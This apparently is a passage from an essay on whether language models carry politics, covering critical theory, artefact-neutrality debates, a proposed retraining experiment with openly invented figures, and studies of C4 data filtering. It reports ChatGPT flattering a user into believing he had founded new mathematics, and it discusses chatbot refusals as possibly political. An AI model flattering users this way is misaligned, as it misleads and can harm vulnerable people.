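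The papers expressed 59 values, most often performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 percent explained how their project met a social need, and 1 percent discussed potential negative effects. The papers' ties to technology companies and elite universities grew closer between the two periods.

These counts are good evidence that influential researchers mostly justified their work by its technical merits. They don't show that the researchers cared about nothing else, since conference papers follow conventions, and a structural engineer who cares about housing may not mention it in a paper on beams. Birhane and her colleagues also argue that the leading values, as the papers define them, tend to concentrate power. For example, the papers usually used "efficiency" to mean handling more data, which helps whoever has the most, when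 it could have meant needing fewer machines. That reading is plausible, but it depends on interpreting the sentences, so a reader could accept every count and still reject it. A sceptic can at least check the counts by recoding the papers, but has no similar way to check Chun's remarks about Apple's advertisements.

The papers also predate ChatGPT, and researchers' values don't by themselves show how a model will answer. To connect the two, a critic would need to show that pursuing performance changes what a model writes about a subject such as rents. Olmo 3 may be an example, because its team used test scores to set the share of political writing in the training data.

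### Weatherby's "ideology machine"

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, examines the language that models produce. He opens *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (Jacobin, 2023) with a statement that Vanderbilt University's diversity office issued after a shooting at Michigan State University. The office used the stock phrases of such statements to urge the community to come together and care for one another, and credited ChatGPT with the first draft in a footnote. It apologised the next day after an outcry. Weatherby argues that these systems bring ideology to the surface "quantitatively", because they produce the phrases most expected in a given setting.

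In *Language Machines* (2025), Weatherby bases the claim on the theory of the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. For Saussure, a word gets its meaning from its relations to all the other words in the language. "Tenant" means what it does because English also has "owner", "lodger", "guest" and "squatter". A language model learns only these relations, because it is trained on text and not on the things the text describes. Weatherby told Robin Manley in an interview that the result is nevertheless real language. He infers that language can generate new sentences without a speaker's intention. If so, the patterns a model reproduces belong to the culture that produced the text, and a critic can study them without asking what any author meant.

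Weatherby's best example, which Farrell (2025) quotes at length in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, is a model's mistake. The model did well when asked about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous book by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. But when asked about a colleague's much less famous book on Adorno's circle and mathematics, it kept bringing in the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby guesses that two groups of writers had put these words together: scholars in the field and the far right, which accuses Adorno's circle of relativism in its conspiracy theory about "cultural Marxism". He calls such a cluster a "semantic package" and concludes that models can be "forensic with respect to ideology".

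This idea is attractive because phrases that regularly appear together make an opinion sound like common sense, but the example supports it only weakly. Scholars alone could have produced the error, and Weatherby offers his account as a guess, without having searched the training text. With an open model, researchers could look for the far-right pages, retrain without them, and check whether the phrase still appeared.

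The Vanderbilt case is also evidence against part of the theory. Nobody seems to have objected to the wording until they learned where it came from, so the public did care whether a person had meant it. An author's intention may be unnecessary for producing a condolence message but still matter a good deal to the people who receive it. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, says that only the book's final chapter and conclusion "gesture towards" models as latent ideologies, after five chapters on language and computation. He adds that the book's examples come only from English and German.

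### A summary of what people have written

Four social and computer scientists reached a similar position through economics and history in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Large societies, they note, run on crude summaries. A price compresses everything that producers and buyers know about a good into one number, and an election compresses millions of opinions into a result. Each summary is useful because it leaves things out. They argue that a language model summarises written culture in the same way, but that people can also use it to rearrange what it summarises, by turning an argument into a poem or a report into a paragraph.

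The article therefore predicts that models will be most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare or new, so they may make culture more uniform. Models might instead help people find neglected views if developers built several with different perspectives and had them generate arguments against each other. The article supports these claims by comparing models with print, markets and bureaucracies, and offers no measurements of its own.

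A model also summarizes something narrower than a culture. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, point out that training leaves out most of the language people produce, which is ordinary talk. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that companies add the judgements of tens of thousands of paid raters. Weatherby told Manley that "safety" fits awkwardly with the rest of the model, as something not derived from language. The idea of a model as a summary of culture therefore suits a base model better than the chat model people use.

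### Reading the chat window

A chat window has few menus or folders, but it has features that a critic can read as Chun read the desktop.

In "my documents", the first person belonged to the user. In a chat window, the model uses "I" and the user becomes "you". The user also speaks first and the model responds, whereas in Althusser's street scene a policeman calls out and a passerby turns around. Even so, the model's reply can give users an identity. *Reify This*, a 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter by Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht, recalls Allan Brooks, a Toronto father who remarked to ChatGPT that pi seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". The reply addressed him as a discoverer, beginning, "You're tapping into one of the deepest tensions between math and physical reality." Three weeks later he had accepted that role and believed he had invented a new field of mathematics.

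The "I" may matter more for politics. Farrell and colleagues observe that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. This fixes a weakness in Chun's reading of the desktop, which hid only transistors. The chat window hides people who did work and a company that charges for the result. Farrell and colleagues still need evidence that users are mistaken about whom they are dealing with. Some writers are suing over the use of their work to train chatbots, and many users know that chatbots learned from other people's writing.

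A chatbot usually gives one answer in one voice, even if links follow it, while a search engine lists pages with their publishers' names. The chatbot's first answer works as a default because users can ask for another but have to think of doing so. Someone who asks about rent caps and gets three fluent paragraphs on housing supply can't tell that the same model might have started with evictions. The therapist Sascha Altman DuBrul, quoted in The Ideas Letter, says that psychiatry and language models both "present as neutral help". A fair test would give some users one answer and others three different ones, then ask both groups how settled they thought the question was.

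The two-sided format ("supporters say this, opponents say that") leaves the choice to the reader, but it still sets a default, because somebody or something has decided how many sides there are. It also treats the reader as a judge with no stake in the case. A tenant facing a rent increase does have a stake, and a union organiser would speak to her as a party to the dispute. Critics have stronger evidence here than for most features, because developers such as Anthropic have stated in writing that they aim for even-handedness. The charge that the format hides options such as public ownership or tenants' strikes can also be tested, and it would fail if answers regularly included them.

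Critics on the right and the left both read models' refusals as political. City Journal's *The Cadre in the Code* describes asking an early ChatGPT for a script in which an expert explains why fascism is good. ChatGPT refused, and the writer suspected that it had been deliberately biased. In *Content Violation*, a 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter, the artist Xiaowei Wang describes asking several video models for a new version of *Salò*, Pier Paolo Pasolini's 1975 film about fascists who torture and murder their captives, and receiving a content violation notice. Wang borrows Pasolini's term "false permissiveness" for a freedom that extends only to what is already allowed, and argues that attempts to align models with public opinion fix present-day ethics in computing.

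One blocked remake is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Many countries banned the original for decades without AI, and a company has ordinary legal reasons to block sexual violence. But Wang's notice said that a "content checker" had flagged the request, which suggests a filter separate from the model. Such a filter works like the copying restriction in Galloway's account of code, because it stops the request whatever the user says. A refusal that a model has learned is only a likely reply, and different wording may produce a different one.

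**Memory of the user.** Chun thought networks addressed people one at a time, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations does so more thoroughly than any advertisement. If it has stored that a user owns two flats, it may answer her question about rent caps as a landlord's question, while her tenant asks the same question and gets a different answer, and neither sees what the other was told. This applies homophily to a single person, using her past to predict what she is likely to want next. Memory also reinforces the habits that Chun calls ideology in action, since a user who has spent a year explaining herself to one product will be slow to leave it. Where a company turns memory on by default, the old argument about Media Player's defaults still largely applies.

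The concepts of address, defaults and routine carry over from software to trained models because they concern what people see and do on the screen. Critics run into trouble when they try to examine how a model produces what appears there.

### Why nobody can read the weights like source code

A programmer who wanted a chatbot to oppose rent caps could write a line of code telling it to. That line would have an author and a date, and anyone with the source code could find it. A trained model has no such line because it consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how likely each next word is, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers.

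Suppose a training text reads "rent control causes shortages", and the model, having processed the first three words, gives "shortages" a probability of 0.20. The procedure computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

The training procedure then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, and nudges the weight in that direction. If the probability rises to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. The procedure repeats this for trillions of words. People wrote the rule and chose the text, but nobody decided what any particular weight should be, and the sentence about shortages changes weights that also help the model write about football.

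People say that models are "grown, not built", a phrase that *The Story So Far* uses to introduce research on reading them. Anyone with the weights can see every number and which parts of the network become active, but seeing them explains very little. A company that publishes its model's weights therefore reveals much less than one that publishes its source code. Outsiders can still experiment on the model, rather than read it, by running it, altering it and comparing the results.

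Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside models, have had partial success. Anthropic recorded the numbers inside Claude as it processed text and trained a second network to find recurring patterns in them. One pattern appeared when Claude processed references to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in pictures or in English, Chinese or Tagalog text. When the researchers held that pattern fixed and asked Claude what it was, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

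Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht argue in The Ideas Letter that treating these patterns as concepts is reification, the treatment of an abstraction as a thing. They compare it to the way early psychologists extracted a single factor from test scores and named it intelligence. They also object that Anthropic had Claude label the patterns, and that some labels in later experiments by other researchers were nonsense, such as a label about capital T or D for a pattern that responded to the word "In". The criticism of the labels is fair, but the comparison overlooks that Anthropic strengthened its pattern and saw the answers change, while the psychologists could not strengthen their factor in a person and observe the effect. Anthropic's result is evidence that the pattern influences the answers, even if "concept" is too grand a word for it.

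The critical claim faces a different difficulty. Researchers might well find a pattern that makes a model mention housing shortages. It is much less clear what pattern would correspond to never treating homes as anything but property, because that kind of assumption shows up in what the model leaves out.

The same essay is more convincing when it objects to describing AI systems as "grown". Pope Leo XIV, in a 2026 encyclical, described them as more "cultivated" than "built", a comparison the essay traces to Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah. The essay replies that language models "are, in fact, designed". "Grown" is accurate for the weights, but the word can make a company's choices of data, raters and rules seem like natural events. A close reader can therefore still ask who made those choices. Claude's constitution, the long document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude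 to have, can be read like any other text, and Weatherby and his co-writers read it as addressed at once to the public, to the model in training and to an entity the company hopes to create.

### A culture's summary or an owner's instrument

Weatherby, like Farrell and colleagues, treats a model mainly as a record of what a culture has written, while an older line of criticism treats it mainly as something its owner uses. Horning's *The reified mind* gives the strongest version of the older view, drawing on the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács to argue that capital must use any technology for ultimately the same purposes. If this fully explained models, there would be little reason to read them, since they would all mean the same thing.

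Owners' attempts to change their models' politics also fit Horning's view badly. Krugman's *The Road to MechaHitler* discusses how Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok led it to produce antisemitic propaganda, a problem Musk found hard to fix. If owners could set a model's politics at will, Musk would have got the politics he wanted at the first attempt. Other developers have had more success in narrower cases. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), note that Chinese models such as DeepSeek are trained to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, though the training is patchy. Suppressing a topic may be easier than changing an outlook, which affects a great many answers.

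People who control how something is summarized can use the summary for their own gain. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades did summarize the grain's quality, and they made trade easier. They also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. The owners didn't need to falsify any grades, because they profited from controlling the point where grain was graded. A company that chooses what goes into a model and sets its instructions is in a similar position.

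This control can leave the owners themselves ignorant. Farrell and Shalizi imagine an "ideological oracle", a model that officials ask how a general party strategy applies to the manufacture of ball bearings, and that gives a detailed and plausible answer no leader ever wrote. If its makers have trained it to avoid inconvenient facts, the officials will not learn those facts from it either. They cite Maoist China as an example, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

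If models mostly summarise a culture, models from rival companies should share many slants, and those slants should already be present after pretraining. If models mostly serve their owners, the slants should differ between companies and enter through post-training or the system prompt. A single slant could easily have both sources, as when a model learns an opinion from the web and the company decides not to change it.

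## Arguments against treating code as political, and the replies

Chun, Galloway and Weatherby all assume that a technical object can have politics. Many engineers and some philosophers think this is a mistake. Several of their objections are partly right and limit what a critic can reasonably claim about a language model.

### Only people have politics

The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which people can use equally well to build a house or to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes a similar point about GPS, which engineers invented for launching nuclear missiles and people now use to deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes both as supporters of the neutrality thesis. Heyndels says that philosophers rarely argue for the thesis, but that many other people find it obvious and developers can use it to avoid responsibility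 for what their products do.

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt argued in 2014 that artefacts don't contain moral values. As Heyndels reconstructs the argument, if an artefact did contain them, people should be able to observe them there, and they can't. Pitt uses "value" to mean somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which motivates them to act. Nobody has found such an endorsement in a bridge, and someone who opened up a language model would find only billions of numbers.

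Heyndels replies that Pitt confuses endorsing something with the thing endorsed. People can endorse fairness, but fairness isn't the act of endorsing it. The philosopher Boaz Miller had already objected that Pitt's definition rules out values in objects from the start. Heyndels's main reply is that an artefact's purpose is part of what makes it an artefact. A list of a speed bump's physical properties wouldn't tell anyone that it was a speed bump unless they also knew its purpose. They can discover that purpose from ordinary evidence, much as biologists work out what an organ does. Someone who learns that a town put the bump there to slow cars near a school also learns which value it serves, without having to find an endorsement in the bump itself.

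In *Can technology embody values?* (2014), Kroes and van de Poel specify more precisely when an artefact embodies a value. Its designers must have made it for the sake of that value, and using it properly must promote the value because they designed it to. A sea dike that protects people from floods meets both conditions. A speed bump too low for drivers to notice doesn't meet the second, even if the town meant well. A kitchen knife can be used to kill, but it doesn't embody murder because nobody designed it for that.

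By this definition, a chatbot could embody even-handedness. Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed, so they would qualify if the training worked. But a leftward slant that came in through a reward model would not count, because nobody designed the chatbot to have it. Critics mostly complain about slants that nobody chose, so the definition excludes most of what they object to. It would also let developers' models count as free of bad values as long as the developers never checked them for slant.

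Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that definitions of this kind make an artefact's values hard to discover and don't allow them to change. Klenk looks at which actions an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. David Morrow, in an argument discussed by the think tank IEET, holds that technologies can fail to be neutral because they change how difficult or expensive different options are. Either approach would cover an unintended slant, and Heyndels also accepts that harmful functions nobody intended can give an artefact values. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, were still weighing Morrow's position against Pitt's.

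Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample is enough to refute him, and the dike seems to be one. Heyndels mentions a weaker view that is harder to dismiss, since someone might grant that artefacts embody values but maintain that these always conflict and cancel out. A chatbot that will write one speech for tenants and another for landlords seems to be an example, though the speeches cancel out only if they are equally persuasive, which somebody would have to check. Pitt's supporters are right that people bear the responsibility, since a court that objected to a model's slant would fine the company, not the model. A critic can accept that and still claim that the model makes some political outcomes more likely, because that claim is about the model's effects rather than who is to blame for them.

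### Low bridges and hard tomatoes

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", along with what people do within them. He argued that artefacts can be political in two ways. Sometimes people settle a dispute through how they design or arrange an artefact. Other artefacts require a particular kind of authority, or are at least much more compatible with it. His clearest example of the second kind is the atom bomb, because any government that owns one needs a strict chain of command to control it.

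Winner's example of settling a dispute by design was the work of Robert Moses, who directed the building of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways are low, a few of them only nine feet above the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. According to Winner, Moses wanted the overpasses low to keep out buses, and so keep out the poor and black New Yorkers who would have taken a bus to his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

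The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, examined the evidence and concluded that the story was untrue. Caro had relied on two interviews, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who said that Moses had given him the order, and Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured one bridge with a yardstick and assumed that the rest would be the same. Parkways all over the United States excluded buses and trucks anyway, apparently with one exception, near Washington. Visitors could reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads, and a railway had served the island since 1877. American engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have been very expensive and served no purpose. He suggests that Moses, who had each bridge designed to suit its surroundings, was thinking about scenery.

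The ban on buses is a serious objection to the story, since a bridge can't exclude a bus that the law already excludes. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) quotes Shapiro's explanation, which is that Moses knew a later government could change the law, whereas "You can't change a bridge after it's up." That would have been a sensible plan for somebody with Moses's alleged aims. But it also means that the bridges kept nobody out while the ban lasted, so the claim is now about what they would have done if someone had repealed it.

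Later measurements give Caro's account some support. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News, Along With a Debate* (2021) reports that Moses's were substantially lower. Eastbound, they averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four were below eight feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. In *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, Braverman (2017) reads Campanella as finding that Caro was probably right, although Campanella also says the bus ban itself had nothing to do with race.

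The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, replies that a low bridge doesn't prove that its builder was prejudiced, and that most of the people it would have excluded in the 1920s and 1930s were working-class whites. It also cites a bus company's timetable from the summer of 1937 that lists several daily routes from Flushing to Jones Beach. The timetable matters most because, if those buses ran, the bridges did not close the beach to people without cars, whatever Moses wanted.

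In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, Woolgar and Cooper (1999) thought that Joerges was wrong to try to correct the story at all. They called it an urban legend, a tale that people keep telling in new versions whatever the evidence, and denied that anyone was close to establishing Moses's true intentions. Joerges himself had collected some odd versions. In one German article, Moses was an architect, the parkways were Autobahnen and the only way to the beach, and Winner had discovered the low bridges himself.

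In *Scams cannot be busted* (1999), Joerges answered that Moses's intentions had played no significant part in his own argument. He wanted social scientists to handle parables with care, and he doubted that any artefact has the power Winner attributes to it. He also expected people to cite the story less often. But in 2021 a fact-checker examined it again because Pete Buttigieg, the American transport secretary, had mentioned it.

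Woolgar and Cooper may be right that nobody can recover Moses's motive for the low bridges, but people can still measure the bridges and look for records of the bus timetable. The motive also matters least to Winner's general argument, because he wrote that a technology can have politics without any conspiracy behind it. His tomato harvester is therefore a better example than the bridges.

Researchers at the University of California developed the tomato harvester from the late 1940s onwards. It cut the plants and shook off the fruit, and because it handled the fruit roughly, other researchers bred tougher tomatoes, which tasted worse. The machine saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late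 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared, but Winner knew of nobody who blamed these losses on a plot.

Winner attributes the lost jobs directly to mechanization, which may be too simple. The United States ended its guest-worker programme for Mexican farm labourers in 1964, and some growers would have looked for machines, or given up tomatoes, for that reason alone. Historians can't rerun the 1960s without the harvester to see how many farms would have survived, but researchers can retrain a language model with one factor changed and compare the results.

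In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, the philosophers Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) try to rebuild Winner's claim on a different basis. They think Winner's readers have paid too much attention to direct effects, such as stopping a bus, and too little to how artefacts structure the world people share. They borrow an image from Hannah Arendt, who compared this world to a table that both connects and separates the people sitting around it. On their reading, the bridges helped make segregation part of a way of life. This resembles the critical sense of ideology, and it would explain how a bridge could matter to someone who never tried to take a bus under it.

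Longo and Coeckelbergh take Winner's history for granted. Joerges reports that Jones Beach stayed white even though black New Yorkers had several ways to get there, so something other than low bridges must have kept them away. If the bridges separated hardly anyone, they can't have done much to make separation seem normal. The idea might still be right about other artefacts, but the bridges are poor evidence for it.

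### Coordination or control

Even when a technology makes people behave in a certain way, it may only be helping them work together. Designers of office software argued about this in the early 1990s, using the example of The Coordinator, an email program based on the ideas of the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister. Senders labelled a message as, for instance, a request or an offer. The recipient of a request could promise to do it, decline or make a counter-offer, and the program tracked what people had promised and by when. Winograd and Flores drew on speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising and ordering.

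The anthropologist Lucy Suchman adapted Winner's title for her criticism, *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993). She argued that a system that makes people sort their intentions into fixed categories carries an agenda of discipline and control. In conversation, a remark such as "It would be nice to have those figures" may or may not be a request, and colleagues can work out which. If the sender has to label the message and picks "request", a colleague who ignores it is on record as having declined.

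Winograd replied in 1994 that large organisations need explicit categories. Two people at neighbouring desks can rely on hints, but a hospital pharmacist can't dispense penicillin on the basis of a hint. Winograd also accepted that the people who have to live with a set of categories should help design it.

Friedrich Engels had defended coordination much more bluntly in 1872, in an essay that Winner discusses. Engels told anarchists that workers who took over a cotton mill would still have to keep regular hours, because the steam engine would still set the pace. A big factory's machinery, he wrote, was "much more despotic than the small capitalists who employ workers ever have been". Winner responded by asking whether a technology requires a form of authority or whether some group has added it for its own purposes. For example, a steam engine requires everyone to start at the same time, but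 someone other than the owner or his family could choose that time.

We can ask the same question about The Coordinator. Colleagues may well need to know whether a message is a request, but the work could go on without their manager having a list of overdue promises. A set of labels can therefore coordinate and control people at the same time. How much it controls them depends on who can read the record, who can change the labels, and whether anyone can refuse to use them.

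Developers of language models need categories too. If thousands of people rated answers without written guidelines, they would reward different things, and the model would learn inconsistent standards. So having guidelines is not evidence that a company is dominating anyone. Suchman's complaint would apply if the people affected, such as the raters or the users, had no way to get a bad guideline changed. Winograd's reply refutes the claim that imposing a structure is oppressive in itself, but a particular structure may still be harmful.

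### If everything is political

Winner's definition of politics covers any arrangement of power among people, so it includes office seating plans and most marriages. Galloway went further and treated the political interpretation of software as the only coherent one. A sceptic can fairly object that if spreadsheets, chess programs and alarm clocks are all political, people learn nothing about chatbots from hearing that they are political too.

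Winner's own examples suggest an answer, because the best of them compare one design with another. The historian David Noble studied two methods of automating machine tools that used similar electronic and mechanical parts. With record/playback, a skilled machinist made a part once and the machine repeated the movements. With numerical control, somebody wrote the instructions in advance, usually in an office. The choice affected how much managers depended on the machinists, and so how much the machinists could ask for. Calling this choice political is informative because the alternative would have left power in different hands, whereas a different paint color presumably would not have.

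A comparison also shows how strong an effect is. Longo and Coeckelbergh describe Jenny Davis's scale, on which artefacts may demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. A chatbot that won't write a speech in favour of rent caps refuses the action, while one that writes the speech and adds the opposing case at the end discourages it at most. Critics who call both chatbots political without saying more hide a large difference.

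Woolgar also complained, in a passage Joerges quotes, that people who tell stories like Winner's simply announce a technology's effect, when the effect is often what people dispute. This is a good reason to measure effects where possible. A critic of language models should likewise be able to name the choice, the alternative and the difference in the models' answers. For example, a critic might claim that a model trained with one filter supports rent caps less often than a model trained with another. If the two models answer alike, the critic should give up the claim about that filter. The sceptic's objection works against Galloway, whose claims can't be tested this way, but not against a critic who accepts these terms.

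### The complaint from the left

Some Marxists have the opposite worry, that critics of code aren't political enough. In *When Left Theory "Leaves Behind the Dream of a Revolution"*, Wilkie accuses these critics, including Chun, of replacing class with vaguer talk about power and control. He defines class as the division between people who own the means of production and people who have to work for them. He thinks this division ultimately determines all other social relations, so critics should study it instead of menus and source code.

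Wilkie argues that software is stored labour, like every tool since the earliest flints. Someone who codes a phone app relies on the workers who built the computer, generated the electricity and produced the food. He also rejects the idea that people work for Facebook whenever they use it. If a film studio pays Facebook to help it find viewers for a trailer, he argues, this creates no new value, because the studio is only passing on money it made from the labour of the people who worked on the film. In his view, new value comes from programmers, whose work is worth more to the company than their wages.

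In an essay on Chun in Public Seminar, Wark makes a milder version of the complaint, finding labour "curiously absent" from parts of Chun's thinking. This is a little hard on Chun, who wrote about the women who carried out programmers' orders, but Wark gives a good example of what Chun could have added. Structured programming, which Dijkstra campaigned for, also let managers divide a program among many workers and keep control of the quality, so hiding the machine served industrial as well as intellectual aims. Wark therefore suggests studying how code developed together with property. Users first stopped needing to understand their machines, then lost ownership of the software they ran, and then of the data they produced.

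The description fits chatbots rather well. Someone who uses one through a website typically doesn't own the model, can't inspect it, and may be supplying conversations for the next version. Winner's point about the harvester also applies, because only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and such an expensive technology tends to suit those that are already large. Neither the user's position nor the advantage to large organisations would show up in a model's answer about rents.

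But Wilkie overstates the case when he argues that ownership decides everything else. If it did, a company that changed its data filter but kept the same shareholders would see no change in its model's political answers, and there is no good reason to expect that. A change of owner would not necessarily remove a slant either. The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit, but it trains its models mostly on the public web, as companies do, so they could pick up the same assumptions. The labour objection is therefore best taken as a warning about what a study of answers leaves out. A chatbot could be perfectly balanced between the parties while a handful of investors owned it and badly paid raters kept it balanced, and Wilkie could fairly say that the balance did not address his concerns.

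### A model without an author

All these replies concern things that somebody designed. Even the harvester's makers knew they were building a machine to pick tomatoes. A language model seems different because nobody chose its weights one by one, so there is no author whose politics its answers could express. It will also argue for or against rent caps, depending on what the user asks for. On this view, any politics in a chatbot's answer comes from the question.

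The point about authorship is correct, and it counts against reading a chatbot's answer as the company's secret opinion or the model's sincere belief. But an arrangement can favour some people over others without having an author. Winner mentions the buses, pavements and plumbing that shut many disabled Americans out of public life until a movement in the 1970s drew attention to them. Hardly anyone had intended this. Designers had long neglected disabled people, and once this was public knowledge, they had a duty to correct it. Similarly, the team that filtered the Olmo 3 training data to keep only documents containing English presumably had no view about Berlin's rent cap.

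The point about prompts is harder to answer, because it is largely true. Longo and Coeckelbergh say something similar about social media. A bridge stays where it is, so it can affect people the same way for decades. The program that selects videos for TikTok's "For You" page keeps adjusting to each user's behaviour, which therefore partly determines how the program works. They conclude that such systems are political in a changing and indeterminate way, and that nobody should simply apply Winner's account of bridges to them.

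A language model falls somewhere between the bridge and the video feed. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, with the conversation so far, and by chance, since the program usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones. But its weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again, so researchers who have the weights can put the same question to the same model a thousand times and count the answers. The video feed may have changed by the second attempt. A model's stance is thus a tendency, like the bias of a loaded die, which shows over a few hundred throws but is hard to detect from one.

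### Holding the question fixed

Critics can therefore defend a modest causal claim, that changing one choice of data or design can move a model's answer to the same question in a politically relevant direction. For example, a version of a model trained only on English pages could answer differently from a version trained on the same pages plus German ones.

The researchers ask each version two questions about rents, a hundred times each, and count the answers that favour a cap. They then convert the counts to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer over another:

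log-odds = ln(answers in favour ÷ other answers)

Even odds give 0, and odds of about 2.7 to 1 give +1. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Question | English only | English and German | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should rents be capped?" | 40 in favour (−0.4) | 55 in favour (+0.2) | +0.6 |
| "Why do we let landlords bleed tenants dry?" | 80 in favour (+1.4) | 88 in favour (+2.0) | +0.6 |

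Measured in log-odds, the German pages have the same effect on both questions. They raise support by 15 points on the neutral question and only 8 on the angry one because a version that already favours a cap 80 times out of 100 has less room to rise. The wording of the question has an effect of about 1.8 in log-odds, three times that of the German pages. In this example, the sceptic would be wrong to say that the answer depends only on the prompt, although the prompt does have the larger effect.

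A real test needs several precautions. Training involves chance, partly because a model usually starts from random numbers, so two versions trained on identical pages will differ a little. Researchers need to know how large this difference is before they attribute any change to the German pages. They should also train a third version on the same amount of German text but with no articles about housing. If support for rent caps rises in that version too, what Berliners wrote about their rents can't be the whole explanation. Finally, researchers have to decide which changes count as politically relevant before they see the answers, because afterward they could find politics in almost any difference. More support for a cap or more frequent mention of public housing would count, but longer sentences would not.

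If the answers did change, the result would meet the objection about authorship, because the change would matter whether or not anyone had intended it. The prompt couldn't explain the change, since both versions received the same one. The result would also give "political" a definite meaning, since some choices would presumably make no difference to the answers. Nobody would have to rely on what an engineer told a biographer decades after the event. The result would not refute the neutrality thesis, since Pitt could still say that the values belong to the people who wrote and chose the pages.

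The test would barely address the arguments about coordination and labour. It can show that a rating guideline shifts a model's answers, but not whether the raters needed that guideline to do their work, whether they had any say in it, or who made money from the result. Like any comparison of models, it also cannot reveal an assumption that both versions share.

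## Studies that trace answers back to the training data

Most researchers cannot afford to train a large model twice, once with German pages about rents and once without them. Examining the training text is cheaper. Researchers can find out what developers removed from it, count the opinions in what is left, and check whether a model's answers resemble those opinions. Most companies keep their data secret, so much of this work uses open collections.

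### What a list of rude words removes

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words, and they dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Deleting every page that contains a word like "sex" is much more drastic than never suggesting the word.

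*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8 percent, but these pages held 21 percent of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. This is partly because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and such words fell at random, a page of 400 words would have a 96 percent chance of surviving, and a report of 20,000 words would have a 14 percent chance. A filter for rude words therefore removes long documents, such as court judgments and parliamentary debates, more often than short ones.

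The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The removed pages included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage. A model trained on C4 therefore had less of that debate in its training data, though the study doesn't show which side lost more, since opponents of same-sex marriage have to use the same words as supporters.

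Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets and census data to estimate each page's dialect and see whose English the list removed. The list removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. The program may misjudge some web pages because it was trained on tweets, but these differences are large. Still, dropping the list would have changed C4's balance little. Only 0.07 percent of its pages were classed as African American English, and by my simplest calculation, restoring the removed pages would raise that to about 0.11 percent. Most of the shortage of African American English must come from who writes web pages, how they write there, or C4's other rules.

 

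Dodge and colleagues also compared a bias in a model's answers with its training data. They gave a model pretrained on C4 thousands of questions that forced a choice between two people, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to favour the Jewish person and disfavour the Arab one. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so choosing different news sources would change the gap in the training data. The researchers say they did not show that the text caused the model's answers.

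### Blocking sites and scoring pages

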